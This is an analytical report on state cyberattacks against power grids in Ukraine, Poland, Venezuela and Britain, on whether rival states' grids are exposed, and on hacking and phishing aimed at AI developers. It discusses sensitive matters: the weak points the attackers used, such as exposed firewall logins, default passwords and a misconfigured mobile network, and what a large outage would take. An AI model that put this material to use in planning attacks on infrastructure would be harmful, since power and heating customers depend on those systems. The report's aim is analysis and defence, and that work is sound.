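In April 2022, a few weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers tried to cut power in the area served by a regional Ukrainian energy provider, using Industroyer2, a new version of Industroyer. They also used wiper malware, which destroys data, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) by CyOTE, an American government programme that studies such incidents for early warning signs. Ukraine's national response team, CERT-UA, stopped the attempt, and ESET attributes it to Sandworm. Defenders rarely catch an attack on a grid so late in its preparation, and Ukrainian companies' years of dealing with Sandworm probably helped.

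Sandworm succeeded that October. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023), Mandiant's report on its investigation, concludes that the hackers probably tripped a substation's breakers by living off the land, this time using the control system's own tools rather than those on the office network. The hackers had been inside since June or earlier when they cut the power on 10 October. Two days later they released data-wiping malware, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques* describes this as an attempt to limit the investigation.

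The outage lasted less than a day, according to SC Media. Mandiant named neither the victim nor the number of customers affected. A mass missile attack hit Ukrainian infrastructure the same day, so it is hard to say how much the hacking added to the disruption. John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst, thought the purpose was mainly psychological. Missiles have done far more lasting damage to Ukraine's grid than hackers have, because crews can't restore a burned transformer by closing breakers.

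### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation that usually has no staff. Every substation the hackers entered had a firewall with a login page open to the internet, and a password alone was enough to get in. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have opened several. Inside, much of the equipment still had the manufacturers' default passwords.

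The hackers damaged whatever equipment they could reach. They loaded faulty software onto the controllers that pass measurements and commands between the farm and the grid company, or deleted the controllers' files. They also wiped some of the workstations, cut off access to communication equipment and, in two cases, disabled the relays that detect electrical faults. They seem to have automated part of the process.

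The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating because the turbines and panels didn't need the messages that the broken controllers had carried. CERT Polska thinks the hackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Losing all 30 sites would still not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026), a summary by Thailand's response team, puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or 5% of the country's output.

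Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* argues that the same kind of access could interrupt supply if the attackers knew each site better or reached more sites at once. These attackers disabled many controllers without turning off any wind farms, which fits Assante and Lee's point that disabling a control system is easier than making it do something planned.

#### The two heat plants

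The larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network on and off since March 2025. They looked for machines with "scada" in their names (SCADA is software for supervising industrial equipment), and in July they copied the whole login database, as Volt Typhoon does. CERT Polska thought the intruders' behaviour suggested that the same people were responsible for the intrusions in the spring and summer and at the end of the year, but couldn't fully confirm it.

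On 29 December the hackers tried to run a wiper called DynoWiper across the plant's network, but ESET's security software blocked it. ESET found that they altered the program and tried again twice that day, probably without success. The samples ESET found were built to destroy data on ordinary computers and contained nothing aimed at industrial equipment. Had the wiper worked, it would have caused chaos in the company but might not have stopped the heating.

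The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, became known only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the hackers got in. They first took over a cellular router at a wind farm. The router was on a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its sites. A wrong setting let any device on that network contact any other, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used such a route.

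The hackers explored the plant's control network for a week. On the morning of the attack, they stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and the water treatment system, and locked the staff out with new passwords. At about 7:30, while the hackers were still in the network, the staff started repairs. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. The plant was down for a short time, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

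The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that maintenance was under way at the plant, and that staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because of the other attacks that day, and needed more than three months to work out what had happened. The hackers had destroyed most of the evidence, but one router ran old software that kept its logs through a reset. Without the other attacks, this one might have been recorded as an engineer's error. Others like it may have gone unrecognised, so any count of cyberattacks on power supplies is a minimum.

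#### How close Poland came to a blackout

Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that defenders had thwarted the attack and the system was never at risk, but a senior minister said Poland had come "very close" to a blackout. CERT Polska's findings support Tusk, at least for the electricity grid.

The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (July 2026) claims that the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. CERT Polska writes instead that the larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, and The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* also describes a threat to heating. The British figure may come from unpublished intelligence, but more likely someone reported heat customers as electricity customers. Losing heating in that weather would still have been dangerous.

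#### Which Russians?

The investigators agreed that the hackers were Russian but disagreed about which agency they worked for. ESET found that DynoWiper was most like an earlier wiper that Sandworm had used in Ukraine, since both skip certain folders and treat large files differently from small ones. ESET attributed DynoWiper to Sandworm with medium confidence. Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, its label for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

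CERT Polska thought the wiper did not resemble Sandworm's tools closely enough to identify the hackers. It also traced the servers and hijacked routers they had used. These largely matched the network of Static Tundra, a different group with links to the FSB.

The two findings don't exclude each other, because they rest on different evidence. ESET attributed only the wiper, couldn't see how the hackers first got in, and acknowledged that another group might have gained access for them. In 2025 it had seen one group break into Ukrainian organisations and hand them over to Sandworm. But Sandworm belongs to military intelligence and Static Tundra to the FSB, and nobody has produced direct evidence that the two worked together in Poland. The FSB is the better guess, because hackers can copy one another's methods more easily than they can share a whole network of hijacked routers.

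In July 2026 Britain and the EU's member states also blamed the FSB's Centre 16, and Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, lists Static Tundra among the names Britain gave for the unit. The British announcement contains no technical evidence, though CERT Polska had published a good deal. Russia routinely denies such accusations, and President Putin had called the European allegations baseless a month earlier. The Russian state was very likely responsible, and it is fairly likely that the FSB carried out the attack. CERT Polska didn't attribute the attack on the smaller plant, but the hackers reached that plant through a wind farm's firewall on the same day, so the same people were presumably responsible.

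In 2022, American prosecutors charged officers of Centre 16 with breaking into energy companies. The unit was known for years for collecting information and access, and CERT Polska calls the Polish attack the first destructive act publicly attributed to it. A group's past restraint is therefore weak evidence about what it will do with its access later.

### Caracas, January 2026

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American forces bombed sites in and around Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. The United States was clearly the attacker, but how the power went out is in doubt.

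Officials speaking on the record hinted at a cyberattack but didn't describe one. President Trump said afterwards that the lights of Caracas had been largely turned off "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named Cyber Command among the organisations that helped clear a path for the aircraft, but didn't say it had cut the power.

About two weeks later, the *New York Times* went further and reported, citing unnamed American officials, that a cyberattack had cut the electricity for a few minutes in most of the city and for up to 36 hours in some neighbourhoods near the base where the soldiers seized Maduro.

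Hackers could have caused the few minutes of darkness across the city by opening breakers, then closing them or letting the operators do so. Bombs could also have caused it, since an explosion that damages a line can trip breakers over a wide area until operators reroute the power. The 36-hour outage near the base looks more like physical damage, because the fighting was there and closing a breaker doesn't take that long. Hacking and bombing may both have cut power. The officials who spoke publicly gave no technical evidence, and they had reason to want other governments to believe in American abilities. A cyberattack on the power supply is plausible here, but the evidence for it is much weaker than in Ukraine.

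### Britain and the Iranian campaign, 2026

In July 2026 a small British power plant stopped working after a cyberattack. *The Telegraph* first reported the attack on 23 August, and its sources said the plant had been offline for four days. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator", according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. His department said the wider electricity system was never at risk, Mint reported. The authorities did not disclose the site or the method, and there is no sign that any customer lost power.

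Iran's responsibility is less certain. The official statements quoted by Help Net Security and Mint don't mention Iran, and both outlets hedge with "suspected" and "allegedly". But Jones (2026), in *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack*, wrote that government officials had confirmed an attack linked to "Iran-nexus hackers", though the headline still says "suspected". "Iran-nexus" could cover Iranian officers, contractors or sympathisers. No British agency seems to have issued a formal attribution like the one for Poland.

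The circumstances point towards Iran. The United States and Israel had been at war with it since February, and Britain was letting American forces use its bases for limited operations against Iranian missile sites. In July the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, declared any base used against Iran a legitimate target. Around the same time, hackers hit more than 30 community water utilities in the United States. But independent hackers who sympathised with Iran could have had much the same motive and timing, and the public can't examine the evidence that makes Iran the leading suspect.

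The generator's four-day shutdown was longer than any of the Ukrainian outages, but those left customers without power. When a small generator stops, other plants make up the difference, so its owner may leave it off for days while investigators make sure that the intruders have gone. A distribution company with 225,000 customers without power in December has to reconnect them before investigating. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Help Net Security that four days could even be a quick recovery, depending on the extent of the attack.

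The campaign was still going on at the end of the year. On 4 December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported that a group called CyberAv3ngers was targeting industrial control systems at British and American water and energy companies. The same group carried out the earlier attacks on American water utilities, and government and private experts have linked it to Iran. The report's information comes from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which says the hackers used to deface computers that monitor industrial processes and now sabotage computers used for safety.

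Defacing a screen is mostly a nuisance, but sabotaging a safety computer, which shuts a process down before it becomes dangerous, may stop the plant or, worse, leave it running without protection. However, "targeting" also covers failed attempts, as it did with the American power companies that QTFY scanned, and the group's usual victims have been small and poorly protected. The campaign gives more reason to worry about accidents at individual sites than about a national blackout.

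### How far this is from a national blackout

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe for the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimates that a blackout would have to affect about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage to the United States. Such a blackout would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as the largest known cyberattack on a grid.

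The Ukrainian figures support this. If all 225,000 customers in 2015 had lost power for the full six hours, the total would have been about 56,000 customer-days. A week-long outage affecting 100 million people would total 700 million person-days, about 12,000 times as many. A customer is often a household of several people, which would lower the ratio, but most customers got their power back in less than six hours, which would raise it. GovAI's figures also imply that a day without electricity costs the economy about $140 per person. The real cost would depend on the weather, who lost power, and how long hospitals and water companies could run their generators.

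An older, better-known and even larger scenario came from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, which in 2015 imagined an attack on generators that left 93 million people in 15 U.S. states and Washington, D.C. without power. Lloyd's estimated the cost at $243 billion, and at over $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to Insurance Journal. According to Power Magazine, the attack makes generators catch fire and destroys some of them, so some power would return within days, but places such as New York City would have intermittent blackouts for weeks.

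The scenario makes a generous assumption about how easily the grid would fail, since the attackers have to disable only 10% of the generators they target, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune reported that Lloyd's gave the event a "return period" of 1 in 200, which in insurance usually means a chance of about 0.5% a year. Insurers write such scenarios to find out whether they could pay the claims, so they choose events that are extreme but possible. The scenario therefore estimates what a very bad outcome would cost, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could cause one.

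*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attack larger than those in Ukraine but smaller than these scenarios. A leading state-level hacking group wants to be able to knock out a large part of the American grid in a crisis. About a million customers lose power, and the grid loses 3 to 5 gigawatts of demand. The attackers want to inflict billions of dollars in losses without doing enough damage to make retaliation certain. These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast, but a million customers is only four to five times the number who lost power in Ukraine in 2015, which makes this case much easier to believe than the Lloyd's scenario.

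#### Why a wide outage is hard to cause

A few hackers with access to one power company's controls can cut power to a town. To cut power to a region, they have to attack enough targets on the same day to overcome the grid's spare capacity. GovAI estimates that this takes dozens to hundreds of targets.

Those targets belong to different companies with different equipment and layouts, so hackers who have learned to operate one substation may have to start again at the next. Each additional company also makes access harder to maintain and discovery more likely. In 2015 Sandworm needed several operators to attack three companies within half an hour. Attacking a hundred would take a much larger organisation or far more automation.

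Automation already works against sites that are alike. The farms attacked in Poland had similar equipment, the same weak passwords and the same kind of firewall, so the hackers could repeat one procedure, though a crude one, at 30 sites. Dragos warns that small wind and solar sites are often alike in this way and are frequently too small for security rules to apply. Wide attacks may become easier as grids depend more on these sites.

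#### Why a long outage is harder still

When a blackout begins, operators start restoring power, investigators look for the cause, and companies can disconnect their control systems from outside networks. GovAI examined two ways attackers might still keep the power off for a week.

Attackers could physically damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as generators or large transformers. But they would also have to defeat the devices that protect this equipment, at enough sites to matter. None of the Ukrainian or Polish attacks is known to have destroyed a large generator or transformer.

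Attackers could instead set off a cascading blackout, in which the failure of some lines overloads others, and then sustain it. Starting one may require hitting relatively few targets if the grid is already under strain. To sustain it, they would have to knock the grid down again while thousands of people work to restore it and defenders remove the hackers' access. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the hackers were still in the network when repairs began. They had changed the passwords and disabled the communication equipment to delay the staff, but the staff still got the plant running again quickly.

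GovAI found no single technical step in either approach that defenders could block to rule out a $100 billion attack. Attackers' main constraint is organisational, since they must coordinate many different skills against many targets at once. That is less reassuring than a technical barrier, because large states are good at organising people. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack. The attacks on record don't show whether they can, because they reflect only what states have chosen to try, and Russia's best hackers may have been saving their best access for something else.

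GovAI thinks attacks that cause about $10 billion in damage would be much easier. At the same cost per person per day, that would mean 10 million people without power for a week, or 70 million for a day. Even this smaller attack would be about a thousand times worse than the 2015 outage in Ukraine.

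## Whether rival states' grids are exposed too

Most of the hackers described so far worked for Russia or China. The vulnerability is mutual only if those countries' own grids can be attacked too. Public information about American access to the Russian and Iranian grids comes mainly from unnamed officials who spoke to the *New York Times*, while information about American access to China's grid comes mainly from the Chinese government.

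### American code in the Russian grid

On 15 June 2019 the *Times* reported that the United States had placed "potentially crippling malware" inside Russia's grid, more aggressively than it ever had before. The story, reprinted in the NZ Herald, draws on three months of interviews with current and former officials. They said the United States had been conducting reconnaissance of the grid's control systems since at least 2012. Some described the newer operations as a signal to Moscow, while others said the aim was to be ready to respond if President Putin became more aggressive.

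Every detail about the grid came from people the *Times* didn't name. John Bolton, the national security adviser, spoke publicly that week, but only about "broadening the areas we're prepared to act in". He and General Paul Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, declined to answer questions about Russia's grid. The *Times* found no evidence that the United States had cut off any power and couldn't tell how far the hackers had got. It called the code "implants", meaning software that can be used for spying or attack. Even if the story is accurate, the United States may not have been able to cause a blackout.

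President Trump called the *Times* report on US hacking of Russia's power grid "a virtual act of Treason" and also "NOT TRUE!", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump calls newspaper report on Russia power grid hacking by US 'treason'* (2019). The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a false story would not reveal a secret. But Trump's denial is weak evidence either way, because two officials told the *Times* they believed nobody had briefed him in any detail. A 2018 law let the defense secretary approve such operations without him, and some officials feared he would cancel them or mention them to foreign governments.

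The National Security Council's response is more informative. Its officials told the *Times* before publication that they had no national security concerns about the details. Governments usually object when a newspaper is about to expose a working operation, so the officials may have wanted Moscow to read about this one. But they might also have let an exaggerated story through if they thought it would frighten the Russians. CERT-EU's *US & Russia mutually targeting their power grids* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, describes the deployment as "alleged" and the publicity as probably part of the deterrent. According to a Bloomberg column republished in *The Moscow Times* (2019), the Russians already knew about the intrusions, and the new message was that attacks no longer needed the president's approval.

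Russian officials gave inconsistent answers. An unnamed security source told state news agencies that Russia saw such attempts and managed to "neutralize" them, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Thwarts U.S. Cyber Attacks on Its Infrastructure* (2019). The Energy Ministry said it had received no information about attacks on its system, a second *Times* story in the NZ Herald reported. Perhaps the security services hadn't told the ministry, but both statements would also have reassured the public, and neither institution was likely to admit that American code was still in place. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called cyberwar a "hypothetical possibility".

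The United States probably had some access to Russia's grid in 2019, given how many officials the *Times* interviewed and that no official objected to publication. It is much less certain that the United States still has that access. Volt Typhoon's hackers had to return to their victims repeatedly to maintain access, and the *Times* story gave Russian companies a good reason to search their networks.

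### The plan to switch off Iran

The older case is better documented, though again mostly by anonymous sources. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) describes Nitro Zeus, an American military plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid. The Obama administration wanted an option short of full-scale war in case nuclear talks failed and Iran attacked the United States or its allies. At its height the project involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. The Americans placed implants in Iranian networks in advance, which is what American agencies mean by pre-positioning when they describe Volt Typhoon.

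The documentary *Zero Days* uncovered the plan, and the *Times* then confirmed its outline through its own interviews. The film's sources spoke off camera, and an actor delivered their words, according to The Algemeiner (2016). The White House and the Pentagon declined to comment because they never discuss contingency plans. Later in 2016, an Iranian official said Iran had uncovered such an American plot. The Algemeiner suspected that he had learned of it from the film, in which case his statement is not independent confirmation.

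Nitro Zeus's planners admitted that they had only a sketchy knowledge of how Iran's networks fit together. They also warned of serious effects on civilians from shutting down large parts of the grid. The government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal. Mazzetti and Sanger don't report whether anyone removed the implants.

Still, the United States could almost certainly reach industrial equipment in Iran. Before Nitro Zeus, a joint American and Israeli operation had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant with the Stuxnet malware. The attackers repeatedly got their software into systems with no internet connection, and they tested it first on identical centrifuges, as in Assante and Lee's second stage. But they refined the malware many times for a single plant, and a national grid has far more equipment to study.

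When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, General Caine said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's "communications and sensor networks". Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) quotes him at length, and he didn't mention electricity. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the omission well, because two months earlier American officials had willingly hinted that hackers had cut power in Caracas. The Americans may have lacked access to Iran's grid, or decided against blackouts because Trump was urging ordinary Iranians to rise up. A former military cyber lawyer told Breaking Defense (2026) that power cuts could still be used, for example to help an uprising in Tehran.

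The same lawyer argued that hackers can turn the power back on, whereas a bombed grid stays down. The planners of Nitro Zeus thought grids were easier to turn off than to restart. Both may be right, depending on the size of the outage. Ukrainian crews needed only hours to close some breakers by hand, but restarting a whole region means restoring generation and demand in small steps that keep the two balanced.

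An American official told The Record that reaching a well-chosen weak point can be "extraordinarily hard" in Iran, China, Russia or North Korea. He was discussing the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, in which American hackers did find such a point. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that Venezuela's energy system was already decaying and its cyber capabilities were undeveloped, so success there is weak evidence of what would work in Iran.

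### What China alleges

On 15 April 2025, police in Harbin, Heilongjiang province, put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list. According to Chinese state media, the NSA had attacked energy, transport, water, communications and defence research organisations in the province around the time of the Asian Winter Games that February, intending to sabotage infrastructure. Chen, Master and Lee report in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* that the Chinese suspected the agents of activating existing back doors in Microsoft Windows. The US embassy didn't answer Reuters' questions.

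The police didn't explain how they had obtained the three names, Fortune (2025) reported. The accusation doesn't identify an energy company, and "attacked" could mean anything from a scan to control of a power plant. A Chinese government report from earlier that month listed 270,167 foreign attacks in 20 days, according to Global Times' *External forces attack China's critical network infrastructure during 9th Asian Winter Games*. But these targeted the Games' competition systems, and none had a serious effect. At more than 13,000 a day, most were presumably automated probes of the kind that reach anything connected to the internet.

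The timing of the Harbin claim is also grounds for suspicion, because the United States had indicted a group of alleged Chinese hackers the month before and the two countries were in a trade war. The claim may still be true, but outsiders have almost no evidence to check.

#### The National Time Service Center

China's next major accusation was much more detailed. On 19 October 2025, the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent years breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps and broadcasts China's standard time. Power companies need accurate clocks to compare measurements from distant substations. The ministry warned that an attack on the center could cause power outages and failures in finance and transport, according to CyberScoop's *China's spy agency accuses NSA of yearslong attack*.

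Early press coverage reported that China had offered no evidence. Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* (2025) said the ministry had released neither forensic samples nor technical indicators. But CNCERT, China's national response team, did publish an analysis, as a correction to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes. The full text, in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布* (roughly, "Ironclad evidence: how the US attacked our time center"), gives a timeline, the functions of 42 tools and modules, and some of the internet addresses the hackers allegedly used. It doesn't include the tools themselves, which outside experts would need in order to test the main claims.

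CNCERT describes an intrusion that began in March 2022, when hackers broke into the phones of more than ten employees. They took a network administrator's login from one phone and used it to control an office computer. Over the next two years they explored the network from that computer, then moved to a firewall and the server that checks logins. The path resembles Volt Typhoon's, except that these hackers relied heavily on custom malware.

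CNCERT attributes the intrusion to the NSA mainly because one tool's code closely matches DanderSpritz, a known NSA hacking platform. The match is evidence of NSA involvement if CNCERT describes it correctly. But a group called the Shadow Brokers published DanderSpritz online in 2017, so another state could have adapted it.

The evidence for sabotage is thinner than the evidence for spying. Nearly everything in CNCERT's account concerns stolen data, with only a brief mention that the hackers tried to attack a ground-based timing system. According to The Record, this system is essentially a backup for China's satellite navigation, so disabling it might do little unless the satellite signals also failed, as they might well in a war. China infers the hackers' intent from where they went, as American agencies did with Volt Typhoon, but it has published less evidence. It seems plausible that the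 NSA spied on the time center, but whether it prepared to sabotage the center is an open question. A power company's control room would also be a different kind of target.

The NSA replied that it "does not confirm nor deny" such allegations. The US embassy in Beijing didn't address the specifics and called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks.

China renewed the accusation in August 2026, a day after the United States seized QTFY's domains. Feng (2026), in the state newspaper article *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*, quotes Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, who accused the United States of pre-positioning for "potential large-scale destructive operations". The article also quotes a claim by the Chinese security company 360 that it detected several major attacks by North American groups in 2025 on infrastructure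 operators, including energy companies, but 360 names no victim and shows no evidence. The article also alleges spying on Chinese AI developers.

American sources lend some support to China's suspicions. The "lights in Beijing" strategy described by Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security policy official, would have required access to Chinese infrastructure. According to OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. The sources were again unnamed. The report suggests that the Pentagon wants to learn more about Chinese grids, but not how much it already knows. Neither account identifies a Chinese power company that American hackers have entered.

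### Comparing the grids

Without reliable information about access, the next best evidence is how the grids differ. The figures are incomplete and some are old, so they support only rough comparisons.

The American grid has thousands of owners, including small utilities like Littleton's that struggle to protect themselves. In Russia, China and Iran, the state controls most of the grid. A government that owns the grid can order a faulty device replaced in every substation, which no American official can easily do. But central control can help an attacker too. If one company buys the same equipment for a whole country, a tool that works in one substation may work in thousands. An attacker in America must deal with many different systems. State ownership doesn't always unify defence either. Russia's Energy Ministry said in 2019 that the companies managing the country's power system defended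 it separately.

Russia's reliance on foreign equipment made its grid look badly exposed in 2019. About three quarters of the grid's equipment and nearly all its software came from the West, according to the column in The Moscow Times. The state-controlled grid company had 507,000 substations to protect and was carrying out a large digitisation programme. The Energy Ministry said it was moving to Russian technology, and Western sanctions since 2022 must have sped up the move. The sanctions have probably also left some older Western equipment without updates, which would make it easier to attack.

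Miller feared that Chinese suppliers have a route into America's grid, and the Atlantic Council paper advises American utilities to test their controls on suppliers' remote access regularly. American suppliers probably lack such a route into China's grid, because China makes most of its own grid equipment. But in both of China's main accusations, the alleged intrusions began with foreign products, Windows computers in Harbin and a foreign brand of phone at the time center. Even if a country builds its own transformers, its offices can still depend on foreign technology, and most intrusions start in offices.

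According to the column in The Moscow Times, Russia should be able to fall back on manual operation, as Ukraine did, unless an attack has wrecked critical equipment. Krejsa describes the American grid as digital tools on top of an analogue foundation, so crews can probably still operate much of it by hand. A proper comparison would need figures for each country's hand-operated switchgear and trained field staff. Russia may have less of both than it used to if its digitisation has gone to plan.

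Wind and solar farms are another possible weak point, as the Polish attack showed. China has more solar capacity than any other country, while Russia and Iran still get very little of their electricity from solar or wind, so China may be the most exposed of the three on this factor. But exposure depends more on how many sites accept commands over the internet, and whether they share passwords and equipment, than on how much power they produce.

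Tolerance of outages may matter as much as any technical factor. President Obama hesitated to retaliate against Russia partly because he feared that American infrastructure was more vulnerable than Russia's, according to the NZ Herald. Rosenzweig guesses that China may also think American infrastructure is more vulnerable than its own, may trust its defences, or may find disruption bearable. There is little evidence on this, but in the first days of the 2026 war Iran's internet ran at about 4% of normal levels, largely because the government had restricted it, according to CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*. A government willing to do that to its own people might not give in over a few days without electricity. But it wouldn't choose a blackout, whereas it chose the internet shutdown, which also helped it control information and may have kept some hackers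 out.

Together, these factors suggest that a capable state could disrupt some part of each of the three rivals' grids. They don't show that the United States could do as much damage to China as China could do to the United States.

### Why the public knows less about Western access

When American authorities discover Chinese hackers, some of what they find becomes public. Prosecutors file affidavits, agencies publish advisories, utility managers talk to journalists and witnesses testify to Congress. Many of the largest security companies are American or sell mainly to Western customers, so they see Chinese and Russian hackers far more often than American ones. These companies also have little commercial reason to expose their own government.

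A Chinese utility that found American malware would presumably report it to the authorities, who would then decide whether to tell anyone. Announcing the discovery would embarrass the utility and show the Americans what China had found. Chinese and Russian agencies also have less credibility abroad, so their accusations get less attention even when they include evidence. The Record noted that neither China's allies nor private companies backed its claim about the time center, whereas two months earlier more than a dozen countries had joined an American advisory about Chinese hacking.

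American officials risk prosecution for revealing classified operations. The Trump administration has talked about cyber operations more openly than its predecessors, but only after carrying them out. If the United States announced that it currently had access to a Chinese substation, it would probably lose that access.

The best hackers may also stay hidden for a long time. Schneier (2022), in *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation*, summarises a 2022 report by Pangu Lab, a Chinese security company. Pangu noticed an intrusion in 2013 but could map the wider campaign only with the help of the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked. It then counted more than 287 targets in 45 countries over more than ten years.

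We can infer very little from the thin public evidence about how much access the United States has to Chinese power companies. If it had deep access to a hundred of them, the public would probably see a few leaks, some Chinese accusations with incomplete evidence, and a refusal by the NSA to comment. The public would see much the same if the United States had access to two. People who assume the United States must be secretly ahead are therefore guessing too.

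Foreign governments can search their own networks for intrusions instead of relying on public evidence. An anonymous Russian security source claimed in 2019 to have seen American intrusion attempts. But governments find only what their defenders are skilled enough to detect, so even China and Russia may not know how exposed they are.

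## What states have done to AI developers, and how well developers are protected

AI developers have disclosed much less about foreign hacking than power companies, which have sometimes told Congress or the press when they found foreign hackers in their networks. The publicly known cases are mainly failed attempts, one large theft by an employee, and a great deal of copying through customer accounts. None of the cases below is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by a state.

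### Breaking into the network

The best-known break-in at an AI developer probably wasn't a state's work. In early 2023 a hacker entered an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their research and copied details about the design of the company's technology. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

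OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, since the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They didn't inform the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The story came out in July 2024, when anonymous sources spoke to the *New York Times*. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in FOX Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* then confirmed that the company had fixed the underlying security problem.

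The executives reached their view of the hacker without the FBI, which can compare an intruder's servers with those in other cases. They may well have been right, but even a private hacker can sell what they find to a government.

Operation Aurora, an older intrusion, has a much clearer link to a state. Google disclosed it in January 2010 and traced it to China. The hackers stole trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies. RAND lists it among severe breaches of companies that had invested heavily in security, and cites a press report that the hackers could have altered Google's source code. The case is too old to be evidence of how well Google protects its AI models today.

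In the most relevant recent campaign, a group Google calls UNC6508 broke into American and Canadian research institutions looking for information on artificial intelligence and other subjects, such as drones, cyber warfare and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*. Google's security researchers found the group in late 2025 and consider it sponsored by the Chinese state. The victims Google described were hospitals, academic medical centres and military health institutions, and no one has disclosed an attack on an AI developer as part of the campaign.

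CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected* reports that a Chinese espionage group entered a medical research university's network in September 2023 and was still there in November 2025. Google still doesn't know how the group first got in. It thinks the known victims are only a fraction of the total, so an AI company could be among the rest. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google said it suspected the group of running AI models on its victims' cloud computers.

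### Phishing

In 2024 OpenAI said that a group called SweetSpecter had tried to phish its staff, which means tricking them into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users and emailed employees to ask for help, according to *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024). The emails contained malware, but OpenAI's security controls stopped them before they reached anyone's corporate inbox, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees*.

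The hackers were probably in China, but the evidence that they worked for the state is weaker. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) relied on "an assessment from a credible source" that it didn't name, and called the group only "suspected China-based". Proofpoint, a security company, had reported that year that the same group was targeting AI specialists in universities, government and private companies, including OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. Proofpoint may have been OpenAI's source, in which case these aren't two independent findings. China has repeatedly denied that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024) notes.

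A second group targeted people who advise on AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls the group TA419 and describes it as "China-aligned". In July 2026 its hackers wrote to specialists at think tanks, universities and law firms, posing as real experts, including Lynne Parker, a former White House science official. They invited the specialists to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that didn't exist. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake login page.

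Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* reports that the phishing page passed the victim's details to Microsoft as they typed, so it could get past the one-time codes that protect most accounts. In February the group had also posed as a senior Anthropic employee to contact a think-tank analyst. According to ITPro, the fake employee wanted feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hackers used an AI developer's name, but there is no sign that they attacked the developer.

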